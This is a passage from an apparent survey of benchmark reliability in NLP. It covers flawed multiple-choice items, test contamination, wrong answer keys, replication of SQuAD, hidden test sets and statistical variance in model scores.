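| AQuA (algebra) | Examiners | 17 | 22 | 20 | 44 |
| SuperGPQA | Experts and a model | 6 | 27 | 10 | 77 |
| TruthfulQA | Researchers | 47 | 83 | 6 | 97 |
| CommonsenseQA | Crowdworkers | 6 | 14 | 4 | 96 |
| OpenBookQA | Crowdworkers | 4 | 51 | 21 | 90 |
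| PIQA (everyday tasks) | Crowdworkers | 5 | 88 | 20 | 92 |
| QASC (science) | Crowdworkers | 6 | 13 | 4 | 97 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | Crowdworkers | 0 | 52 | 23 | 95 |
| HellaSwag | A model | 0 | 84 | 14 | 100 |

Exam questions had fewer writing errors but turned up online more often, largely because students and tutors post them as study aids.

Excluding items whose question the models had inferred cut TruthfulQA's apparent shortcut rate from 83% to 6%. The 6% could be too low, because nearly half of TruthfulQA is online and the models may have remembered some of the questions they seemed to infer, which would hide real shortcuts. It could also be too high, since a model might guess the wrong question and still choose well by ruling out false statements, which is a legitimate use of knowledge.

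### How far to trust the judges

Balepur and colleagues compared the automatic judgments with their own labels. On shortcuts, GPT-5 agreed with the human annotator on 82% of items, with a kappa of 0.61. On web copies, the best combination of search engine and model agreed on 71%, with a kappa of 0.44. When that combination reported a copy, it was right 86% of the time, but it missed many copies that people had found, so the online rates in the table are probably too low.

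The writing rules were harder to judge. The best single model reached a kappa of 0.53 on benchmark questions and 0.33 on exam questions, although the audit did somewhat better by using the best model for each rule. If a judge wrongly reported a violation 5% of the time on each of the 19 rules, and its mistakes were independent, about a quarter of faultless questions would have two or more "errors". Some rules also conflict with a benchmark's design, such as the one that forbids asking for the end of an unfinished sentence, which many HellaSwag items do. The rates near 100% therefore overstate how many questions are unusable, though the gap between exam questions and crowdworkers' questions is too wide to be all judging error.

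### Scores on flawed and unflawed items

Ten models from 2024 and 2025 then answered the questions. These are their average accuracies, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Found online | Not found online | Two or more writing errors | Fewer than two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85 | 75 | 77 | 83 |
| ARC | 90 | 87 | 86 | 89 |
| TruthfulQA | 76 | 78 | 77 | 93 |
| SuperGPQA | 47 | 48 | 45 | 57 |
| Average over benchmarks | 78 | 76 | 75 | 84 |

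Models scored ten points higher on MMLU questions that are online, as one would expect if the questions had leaked. But in eight of the twelve benchmarks, models did slightly worse on questions found online, and two of the other four had almost no such questions. Even in MMLU, the questions that students share may simply be easier or more standard.

The pattern for writing errors is much more consistent. Models scored lower on items with two or more errors in all eleven benchmarks that allow the comparison. HellaSwag doesn't allow it because every item had at least two. Some of the unflawed groups are tiny, and TruthfulQA's 93% comes from about a dozen questions. Harder questions may also be harder to write clearly, which would explain part of the gap. Models averaged 73% on items with shortcuts and 77% on the rest, so these shortcuts don't seem to have inflated the scores much.

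Removing either the online items or the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of the ten models. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved models by up to two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, GPT-5 fell from first to second, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of items at random 100 times and averaged the results. Random removal only swapped the models in second and third place.

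A change of order among the top three models is not surprising, because they were within 1.3 points of each other on the full set and the cleaned set keeps only about one question in six. Still, a customer choosing among those three would have picked a different model using the cleaned set, and the difference was larger than removing questions at random produced.

### Repairs that bring new errors

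MMLU-Pro filtered MMLU's questions, added others, and used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, giving each question up to ten options. This made the test harder, as intended, and average accuracy for the ten models fell from 79% on MMLU to 63%. But according to the audit, the share of items with an implausible wrong option rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The reference answer is "zero", but the added option "does not change" is also correct.

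The extra options also made shortcuts more useful. The guess-adjusted score removes the share of right answers that guessing would produce:

$$\frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where *a* is accuracy and *k* is the number of options. Chandak and colleagues' choices-only scores of 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro look alike, but the adjusted scores are about 19% and 34%. A likely reason is that model-written options differ in style from the original answers, and a trained model can learn the difference.

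In a similar case, GoldenSwag kept the HellaSwag items with fewer faults, and the share with several right answers fell from 18% to 4%. But the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%, and the trained model's choices-only score rose from 87% to 93%. MMLU-Redux, for which experts reviewed about 3,000 MMLU questions, did better. Its audit scores hardly changed, and average accuracy rose by two points.

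In *Turkish MMLU Pro*, Bayram (2026) isolated the effect of extra options more cleanly by keeping the same five-option Turkish questions and adding five options to each, copied from other questions on the same subject. GPT-6 Astra, running at a low reasoning setting, answered 981 of these questions in both forms, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. It got 115 questions right only in the five-option form, and on 102 of those it chose one of the added options in the ten-option form.

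Fewer lucky guesses explain almost none of this drop, since scores adjusted for guessing fell by just as much, from 92.1% to 81.2%. The more likely cause is that many borrowed options were also correct. Accuracy fell by 24.4 points on questions that ask which option is *not* true or is an exception, compared with 5.9 on the rest. An option copied from an unrelated question is quite likely to be a correct answer to these questions. Human reviewers, with some undocumented help from software, checked 200 questions and recorded more than one right answer for 47 of them in one set of records and 31 in the other. The order and lettering of the options also changed, which can affect scores by itself but would not explain why the model chose the borrowed options.

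*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) avoids the need to write new options by replacing one random option in each question with "None of the above". Across six benchmarks, this lowered the scores of 18 open models by about 12 points on average, but some lost far more than others. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74.7% to 54.9%, while Llama-3.1-70B, which had started only two points ahead, fell to 67.0%. The change breaks one of the 19 writing rules. It can also make a question wrong, because "None of the above" is not clearly right if the best answer was deleted and a second-best one remains. About a fifth of MMLU's questions have a second-best answer of this kind, so Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find them and left them unchanged.

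### Finding wrong answer keys

Errors also spread when one benchmark's makers take questions from another. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found mistakes from MMLU-Pro's answer key in later benchmarks that reused its questions. They looked for wrong keys by comparing how strong and weak models answered each item. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes the probability that a model's answer matches the key as

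$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function *σ* rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The probability starts near *c* for very weak models and approaches *d* for very strong ones. On a sound item, *d* should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models will more often choose the truly right answer and so match the key less often. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, with *d* fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged it if the second version fitted better.

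They applied this to the answers of 114 models on about 19,000 items from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, weighing the judgments of several strong models, found that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong key. A mistake that all strong models share could therefore be counted as an error in the key. They also found that Skywork-Reward V2 matched the suspected wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the benchmarks' questions, or on data made to resemble them.

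Automatic checks like these are best used to decide which items people should read first. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several warning signals, based on the probabilities models assign to the options, against the expert labels in MMLU-Redux. Each signal identified between two and four of nine items the experts had marked as flawed.

### Comparing scores across versions

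A model's scores on two versions of a benchmark can differ for reasons unrelated to the model. The 16-point gap between MMLU and MMLU-Pro combines the effects of fewer lucky guesses, harder wrong options, different questions and more items with two right answers. If 22% of MMLU-Pro's items and 10% of MMLU's really have a second right answer, a model that knew every answer and chose evenly between the two would score 89% on MMLU-Pro and 95% on MMLU.

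A lower score on a "Pro" version is therefore weak evidence that models lack the skill. An old model's MMLU score is also little help in comparing it with a new model that has only an MMLU-Pro score. Comparing them fairly requires running both on the same version. To find out what a revision changed, an evaluator can follow Bayram and give one model the shared questions in both forms, then read the ones it answered correctly only in the original form. Bayram offers the ten-option Turkish set for studying these errors, not for ranking models.

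## Testing on newly written or hidden questions

A revised benchmark may give lower scores because of the repair itself or because of other changes made at the same time. A cleaner check is to write new questions using the original method and test systems built earlier on them. Miller and colleagues did this for SQuAD, and their results are the strongest case in NLP for fixed test sets.

### Repeating SQuAD's collection

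Miller and colleagues got the original collection code from SQuAD's creators. They sampled 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, used the text as it stood around June 2016, and chose paragraphs that matched SQuAD's in length. Crowdworkers had the same instructions, interface, time per paragraph and inflation-adjusted pay as the original workers. One worker wrote up to five questions on a paragraph, and at least two others answered them. The procedure differed in two small ways. The original crowdsourcing platform had closed, so the researchers hired workers directly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each worker handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

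They then used the same procedure on *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Only the source text changed in these tests, whereas Sen and Saffari's five datasets differ in who wrote the questions, how long the answers are and much else.

The researchers tested more than 100 systems. Teams had uploaded these programs to the SQuAD leaderboard, so the researchers could run each one exactly as submitted. Three of the researchers, whose answers gave the human score of 95.1 on the original questions, also answered about 1,000 questions from each new set.

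| New test set | Items | Average drop in F1, systems | Average drop in F1, people | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The last two columns describe the straight line that best fits a plot of each system's new score against its old score. The slope is the difference in new score that goes with a one-point difference in old score. R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for, and it would be 1 if every system lay exactly on the line.

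People lost at most three points on any set, so the Reddit and Amazon questions were still answerable. It is unclear why the systems found them hard. The researchers checked whether the new sets had more of the answer types that systems find difficult, but that would have lowered scores on Reddit by only two or three points, and the actual drop was 14. Differences in sentence structure between question and passage predicted a drop of 1.9 points. Removing faulty questions and answers from the Amazon set changed the average score by less than 0.1 points.

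Systems' SQuAD scores predicted their scores on new Wikipedia questions well but were far higher than their scores on questions about product reviews.

### Why a straight line counts against overfitting

The argument from ImageNet applies here too, since the leaderboard's systems came from several years of papers. If later teams had adapted to the old test, their scores on new Wikipedia questions would have levelled off and the points at the top would have bent away from the line, but neither happened.

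The slope of 0.92 could reflect some overfitting, because it means that better systems lost slightly more. BiDAF, an early system, fell from 77.2 to 76.5, and XLNet, the leader, fell from 95.1 to 92.3. XLNet's lead over BiDAF was 17.9 points on the old test and 15.8 on the new one, so even if overfitting caused the whole difference, about seven-eighths of the progress was real. Overfitting probably caused little of the difference, since human readers, who had never tuned anything on the old questions, also lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia questions. Slightly noisier reference answers would explain both the human drop and the larger drops for better systems, because noise lowers near-perfect scores the most.

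The development part is a tougher test because its answers are public and teams constantly use it to choose settings. Scores on it still closely matched scores on the private test part, except for three systems that had trained directly on the development data. The comparison can therefore detect training on the questions, and it showed almost no effect from ordinary tuning.

### A model of the line

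Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall so far without changing the order. Suppose every item has a difficulty, and the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Each system has one skill, *s*, and gets an item of difficulty *τ* right with probability Φ(*s* − *τ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. Averaging over the items gives the system's accuracy:

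$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides (the "probit scale") leaves a quantity that depends linearly on *s*. For two test sets, one can solve the first equation for *s* and substitute it into the second, which gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{new}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{old}) + v$$

*u* and *v* depend only on the two test sets, and *u* is always positive, so the systems keep their order however much harder the new set is. If the sets differ only in average difficulty, *u* is 1 and every system drops by the same amount on the probit scale. On the ordinary score scale, weak systems then lose more than strong ones, which is why the slope on Amazon reviews is above 1.

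The model fits the Amazon results surprisingly well. The predictions below come from subtracting 0.58, a value chosen to fit, from each system's old score on the probit scale.

| System | Old SQuAD test | Predicted, Amazon | Observed, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.6 | 56.2 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.9 | 80.8 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.4 | 85.7 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 85.9 | 81.7 |

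F1 is not strictly an accuracy measure, and Recht and colleagues warn against taking the model as the true explanation. The model does show that a ranking is stable only if one number per system sums up its ability on both test sets. That condition fails for XLNet and for attacks aimed at a particular weakness. When Miller and colleagues ran the same systems on Jia and Liang's paragraphs with a misleading sentence, the best-fitting line accounted for only 73% of the variation.

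### The same pattern elsewhere

Recht and colleagues also built 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Researchers had probably tuned on CIFAR-10 far more heavily than on ImageNet because experiments on it take little compute. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a much weaker one fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Across all the models, a one-point difference in accuracy on the original test set corresponded to a difference of about 1.7 points on the new one. The order of the models stayed nearly the same, as it had on ImageNet despite an 11-point drop.

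Those two experiments don't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount. The line would then stay straight and only sit lower, as it would if the new images were harder than the old ones. Inflation of this kind is less likely for SQuAD, because the systems' scores barely fell on the new Wikipedia questions.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, avoids the problem by dividing each test set at random into a public part, used for the live leaderboard, and a private part, which decides the winner. Competitors don't see private scores until the end. Both parts come from the same data, so a large gap between the two scores can't be due to harder questions. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared these scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

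Private scores closely followed public ones in 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. The organisers of the other competition confirmed that its public and private test sets were not comparable. The most popular competition had over 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, which had adapted most to the public scores, some competitions showed inflated public scores, but usually by about a point or less. The gaps between public and private scores were often larger than chance alone would produce, though with nearly 200,000 test items even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

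The exceptions mostly had very little data. One competition had only 90 public test items. Another had about 4,000, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so its effective size was much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues provisionally suggest using at least 10,000 test examples as protection. SQuAD's test set is slightly smaller than that, with 9,533 items.

A determined team can still overfit a public leaderboard. In a 2014 Kaggle contest on detecting Higgs boson decays, one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public leaderboard but finished eighth, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots competitions with wide gaps between public and private scores and concludes that competitors can easily overfit the public leaderboard. However, some of its examples were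 chosen because they had the largest gaps, so they can't show how common the problem is.

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay by Hardt, one of Roelofs's co-authors, reports a more extreme test of rankings. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that is similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

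### Why reuse does less harm than feared

According to statistical theory, a fixed test set soon becomes unreliable once people choose systems by their results on it. In practice, test sets have stayed reliable much longer, and researchers have proposed several reasons.

Overfitting to a test set depends partly on how much researchers learn from each result. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a competition leaderboard that shows a team a new score only if the submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the old score stays, so a team can't build on many small chance gains. Recht and colleagues mention that research communities may follow such a rule without planning to, since only improvements attract attention and imitation. Gorman and Bedrick saw much the same habit as a source of overfitting in part-of-speech tagging. Both views can hold, because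 the protection depends on requiring a clear margin, and a field that publishes every gain of 0.1 points doesn't require one.

Another reason is that the competing systems are much alike. Nearly all of them learn from the same training data by similar methods, so there are far fewer really different systems than submissions. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers agree on many more items than their accuracies alone would predict, and showed that this allows a test set to be reused for longer. If two systems make the same mistakes, chance raises or lowers their scores by the same amount, so choosing the higher scorer does little to favor the luckier system. High accuracy also helps, because it leaves fewer mistakes on which systems can differ by chance.

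Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour one explanation over the other. Under either explanation, a small test set can still be overfitted. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that even the Ladder can overfit severely when the test sample is small.

### Why close rankings still change

The stable rankings on SQuAD are consistent with the taggers changing places under random re-splits, because the SQuAD systems were much further apart. The six taggers lay within 1.3 points of one another, and the lead that vanished was 0.13 points, while the SQuAD systems ranged from 54.7 to 95.1. A straight line fitted across a 40-point range will have a high R² even if neighbouring systems often swap places, since R² mostly reflects the large differences.

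Systems with similar scores often changed places when Miller and colleagues tested them on new Wikipedia questions. Of the 104 systems in the full ranking, which includes a few trained on other datasets, only 22 kept their exact position. Adjacent systems were on average about 0.4 points apart on the old test, less than the margin of error on the new scores, which was about 0.6 points either way. But only two systems moved by ten places or more, and none overtook a system that had led it by more than 2.3 points on the old test. The top five on the new questions all scored 92.2 or 92.3, so their order is not meaningful.

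Changing the source text can shift results much more. XLNet led XLNet-123 by 0.2 points on the old test. On the *New York Times* questions, XLNet scored 84.4 and came 34th, while XLNet-123 scored 92.8 and came third. XLNet's exact-match score fell by about 40 points, four times as much as its F1, which suggests that many of its answers were nearly right but a little too long or short. A customer who followed the leaderboard to choose between the two for newspaper text would have picked the worse model, though either was a safe choice over BiDAF, which scored 73.8.

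Differences in training data also weaken the pattern. Delphi, a system trained on SQuAD and five other datasets, ranked fourth on the old test but first on both the *New York Times* and Reddit questions, scoring 88.0 on Reddit against 85.4 for the next best. Some other systems trained on several datasets gained little or no advantage. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that rankings are stable only when all the models have trained on the same data. That may be too strict, but large language models clearly don't meet the condition, and Hardt doubts that their rankings are as stable as those of the ImageNet years. A wide lead on a public benchmark is weaker evidence of a real difference between two such models than between two SQuAD systems, especially if one of them may have trained on the questions.

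### Keeping some questions hidden

Recht and colleagues would have preferred a test set whose makers had split it at random at the start and kept one half hidden for years, but they knew of none for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Writing new questions later is second best because small changes in procedure can change scores a lot, as their experiment shows. Some recent benchmarks hold back a random part from the beginning.

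Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, describe a Thai legal benchmark of this kind, published in November 2026. Its 1,670 items come from court decisions in 17 areas of law. A model reads the facts of a case and gives a verdict with its reasons, and three language models grade the answer from 0 to 10 by the Thai Bar Council's rules. The makers divided the items into three parts:

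- 500 hidden items, 29 or 30 from each area of law, which decide the ranking. The makers publish neither the text nor the identifiers, and they run every model themselves.
- 498 released items, drawn by the same recipe, which anyone can use for development. None of them shares a question with a hidden item.
- 672 items in reserve, to replace the hidden ones if those leak.

The makers ran 13 models with downloadable weights on both the hidden and released parts, in three settings, to check that the two parts are equally hard. The rank correlation below would be 1 if the models ranked in the same order on both parts.

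| Setting | Range of hidden scores | Rank correlation | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.95–3.66 | 0.967 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| With the relevant law supplied | 1.90–5.83 | 0.995 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| With a search tool | 0.87–4.93 | 0.989 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The agreement is lowest where the scores are closest together, as on SQuAD.

When a benchmark is split at random into released and hidden items, a model should score about the same on both. If it does much better on the released items, it has probably trained on them. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite GSM1k, a private set of arithmetic problems that imitates a public one, on which several model families did up to 13% worse. The drop suggests that those models trained on the public problems, but the private ones were written later and might be harder, whereas a random split makes the two parts similar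 in difficulty.

So far the published comparison covers only the 13 models, and the best of them ranks 17th of 33 on the leaderboard. For the commercial models at the top, the paper gives only scores on the hidden questions. The check would also miss a small gain from cheating, since differences of up to 0.16 occurred without any sign of it.

Private items have become common in other rankings too. According to the same paper, 60% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted combined score, comes from private test sets or tests with withheld answers.

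### What hidden questions can't fix

Developers can learn a little about a hidden test set from every published score, and the information adds up. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract puzzles, who acknowledged that they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. With 100 tasks, one lucky answer adds a percentage point. Judging by the Kaggle evidence, 500 items is also a small set, so NitiBench+ depends on the reserve and on its makers limiting how often each developer gets a score.

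NitiBench+ also includes 13 models that run only on their owners' servers, so those companies have received the hidden questions. The Google DeepMind trial of secure environments addresses this problem. The reference answers in NitiBench+ are passages copied from court decisions, which are not secret. A model that learned those decisions during training would score higher on both the hidden and the released questions, so the gap between the two scores would stay near zero.

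A hidden test set made the same way as the public data has the same shortcuts, so a system that relies on them will score well on both. Hidden test scores also don't measure how well a system handles text from other sources. SQuAD's test set was private throughout, but systems still scored 17 points lower on Amazon reviews than on that test set.

Hiding test questions makes some errors harder to find. Outsiders can't search hidden questions for wrong answer keys or for correct answers the key leaves out, though they can estimate how many there are if a sample drawn the same way is released. Answers can also go out of date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues rechecked their own earlier benchmark after two years and found that 2.3% of its legal citations no longer matched the law, including one on the minimum age for marriage. When a benchmark is hidden, only its makers can run this check.

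Hiding the items does not make close rankings more reliable. On NitiBench+, the top five models scored 7.78, 7.68, 7.55, 7.54 and 7.53 with the search tool, mostly from a single attempt at each item. Among the 13 models tested on both parts, one model's lead over another could change by 0.2 points between the hidden and released items. For example, Gemma 4 31B led SEA-LION v4.8 120B by 1.69 points on the hidden items and by 1.48 on the released ones. That change does not affect the order of those two models, but it is twice the first-place model's lead over the second.

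## Measuring how far a score varies

The 0.1-point lead at the top of NitiBench+ could come from things that have nothing to do with which model knows more law. Six of them commonly move scores in NLP, and each has a measured size:

- The items drawn. If a system gets 80% on 500 items, luck in which items the makers picked could have moved that score by about 3.5 points either way.
- The split. The Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS held up in only one of 20 random re-splits.
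- The training seed, a number that sets a program's random choices. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, trained one system with 86 seeds and got F1 scores from 89.99 to 91.00.
- The prompt and the scoring method. By changing only these and the order of the answer options, Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, got scores from 31% to 89% out of one model on the same questions.
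- Repeated runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 language models the same programming problems five times. On average, a model solved about a fifth of the problems in some runs but not in others.
- The model used as judge. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had one judge model compare the same pairs of answers ten times. Any two runs disagreed on 4.9% of the comparisons, on average.

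An evaluator can average out random variation from items, seeds and runs by collecting more of them. Adding items doesn't remove the effect of the prompt or the scoring method, because the evaluator chooses those.

### The error from a limited number of items

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the accuracy on the whole population of similar items. If a system would get a share *p* of that population right, and the makers drew *n* items from it independently, then

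$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, or 1.8 points. About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, which gives the 3.5 points above. Halving the interval requires four times as many items. The table gives the 95% interval in points above and below the score.

| True accuracy | 100 items | 500 items | 2,000 items | 10,000 items |
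|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.8 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 7.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The formula is rough in the bottom left corner, where a system would get only about five items wrong. For a metric that gives partial credit, such as F1, the standard deviation of the item scores replaces the square root of *p*(1 − *p*).

The formula works well when its assumptions hold. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) checked it on three classification tasks by repeatedly drawing new training and test sets from the same data. The scores varied about as much as the formula predicts.

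The standard error formula that treats test items as independent fails when items come in groups. Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Code Bench*, asked language models to build 50 web applications and tested the results with 473 sequences of user actions, such as signing up and posting a comment. If an application won't start, it fails all of its tests. The researchers therefore computed the standard error from the 50 application scores and got 4.7 points for the best model, which scored 61.8%. Treating the 473 tests as independent would have given about 2.2 points. SQuAD has a milder form of this problem, because several questions share each paragraph.

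This kind of interval covers only the variation that comes from randomly sampling test items. It doesn't account for wrong answer keys, test questions in the training data or a badly chosen prompt. It also describes only one system's score, and comparing two systems that answered the same items takes a different calculation.

### Training the same system again

A neural network starts from random weights and sees its training examples in a random order, so training it twice on the same data gives two different systems. Reimers and Gurevych studied how this affects a published comparison of systems that find the names of people, places and organisations in text. In 2016, Ma and Hovy had reported an F1 of 91.21 and claimed a significant improvement over the 90.94 scored by Lample and colleagues' system. Reimers and Gurevych reran both teams' code, changing only the random seed.

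| System | Published F1 | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

The order of the two systems reversed, and none of the 86 runs of Ma and Hovy's system reached its published score. That score may have come from a lucky run or from a difference in the software. If scores follow bell curves with the spreads that Reimers and Gurevych measured, and each system is run once, the weaker system would beat the stronger one more than a quarter of the time.

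Choosing the run with the best development score doesn't reliably give the best test score. For Lample and colleagues' system, development and test scores were only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.23). The run with the best development score got 90.31 on the test set, while the run with the second-best development score got 91.00.

Reimers and Gurevych also trained 1,830 network designs twice each, on five labelling tasks. The median difference between the two runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.72 points across tasks. The largest difference was 8.23 points, but that is the most extreme of about 400 pairs on its task.

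Two runs can score differently because one is really better, or because one happens to suit the particular test items. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates the two for BERT on the task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. The experiment trained a smaller and a larger version of BERT 1,000 times each. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the small version and 2.24 for the large one. The estimated standard deviations on unlimited test data were 0.21 and 2.08. Most of the variation in the small version was therefore luck with the test items, and the 15% of runs that did best on validation data beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test. Some runs of the large version really were much better than others.

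Training runs that score about the same on a standard test can still differ in what they have learned, so a narrow spread of scores does not guarantee that they will behave alike on other data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual development data, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The ordinary data apparently did little to favor one way of solving the task over another.

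Scores also vary for reasons other than the random seed. Crane (2018), in *Questionable Answers in Question Answering Research*, found that settings researchers control but seldom report can move a question-answering score by more than most published improvements. Bouthillier and colleagues took five tasks, two of them language tasks with BERT, and changed one source of variation at a time, 200 times each, while keeping the others fixed. Drawing new data caused the most variation. Random starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the training examples or a repeated search for hyperparameters, the settings such as learning speed that developers choose by trial. Averaging over a few seeds, the most common precaution, therefore deals with one of the smaller sources.

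### Why extra splits stop helping

Repeating an experiment on new splits of the same data seems to offer as much precision as anyone can afford. If *k* scores with variance *σ*² were independent, the variance of their average would be *σ*²/*k*, which shrinks towards zero. But scores from one dataset are correlated. If *ρ* is the average correlation between two of them, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

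The second term approaches *ρσ*² as *k* grows, and no number of repeats removes it. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the average is 0.44 points after 10 repeats, 0.33 after 100, and 0.32 with infinitely many. The formula for independent scores would give 0.1 points after 100 repeats.

Bouthillier and colleagues used this equation to explain why, surprisingly, an average score became more precise when they added sources of randomness, because the runs then had less in common. The researchers chose the hyperparameters once and retrained up to 100 times. When they changed only the starting weights, the average was never more reliable than one from two fully independent repetitions, each with its own hyperparameter search. When they also changed the data split, the order of the examples and every other random element, the average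 was as reliable as one from 2 to 100 independent repetitions, depending on the task. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 repetitions with a new search each time.

Cross-validation has the same weakness. In the ten-fold version, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their items. If the whole dataset happens to be easy, all ten scores rise together, and the spread between them doesn't show it. The usual standard error is calculated from that spread, so it is too small. It measures how precisely the ten scores estimate the average over ways of dividing this dataset, but most readers want to know about new data.

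Nadeau and Bengio, whose work on the problem dates from 2000, proposed a correction. The spread between the scores, *S*², underestimates the true variance by a factor of 1 − *ρ*. Allowing for that in the equation above gives a variance of *S*²(1/*k* + *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)). They then took *ρ* to be the test part's share of the items used, which turns the last fraction into a simple ratio:

$$SE_{corrected} = S\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{n_{test}}{n_{train}}}$$

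The next table applies it to three designs. The last two have the same number of scores per tagger as the experiments by Gorman and Bedrick and by Szymański and Gorman, respectively. Both standard-error columns are in multiples of *S*.

| Design | Scores | Usual standard error | Corrected | Corrected ÷ usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 10 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| 20 random 80/10/10 splits | 20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 1.9 |
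| Ten-fold, repeated 20 times | 200 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 4.8 |

Increasing the number of scores from 20 to 200 cuts the usual standard error by more than two-thirds but the corrected standard error by less than a fifth. Treating the 200 scores as independent would give an interval about five times too narrow.

The correction is approximate. Nadeau and Bengio devised it for repeated random splits, though researchers also use it for cross-validation, and their value for *ρ* is an educated guess. The real correlation depends on the learning method, and nobody can estimate it reliably from one dataset, because a shift shared by all the scores doesn't change the differences between them.

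### Running a language model more than once

With a large language model there is often no training to repeat, but the answers still vary because the model picks each word partly at random. It may solve a problem once and fail the next time. Many evaluators therefore run every item several times, and Zhou and colleagues worked out how much that can help.

Say that a model solves item *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. Some items are easy for it and others nearly impossible, and *σ_b*² is the variance of these probabilities between items. The other quantity, *μ_w*, is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), which measures how much the result on a given item varies from run to run. For *N* items run *R* times each,

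$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

More runs reduce only the second term. They give a more precise estimate of the model's score on these *N* items, but no information about how it would score on other items the makers might have chosen.

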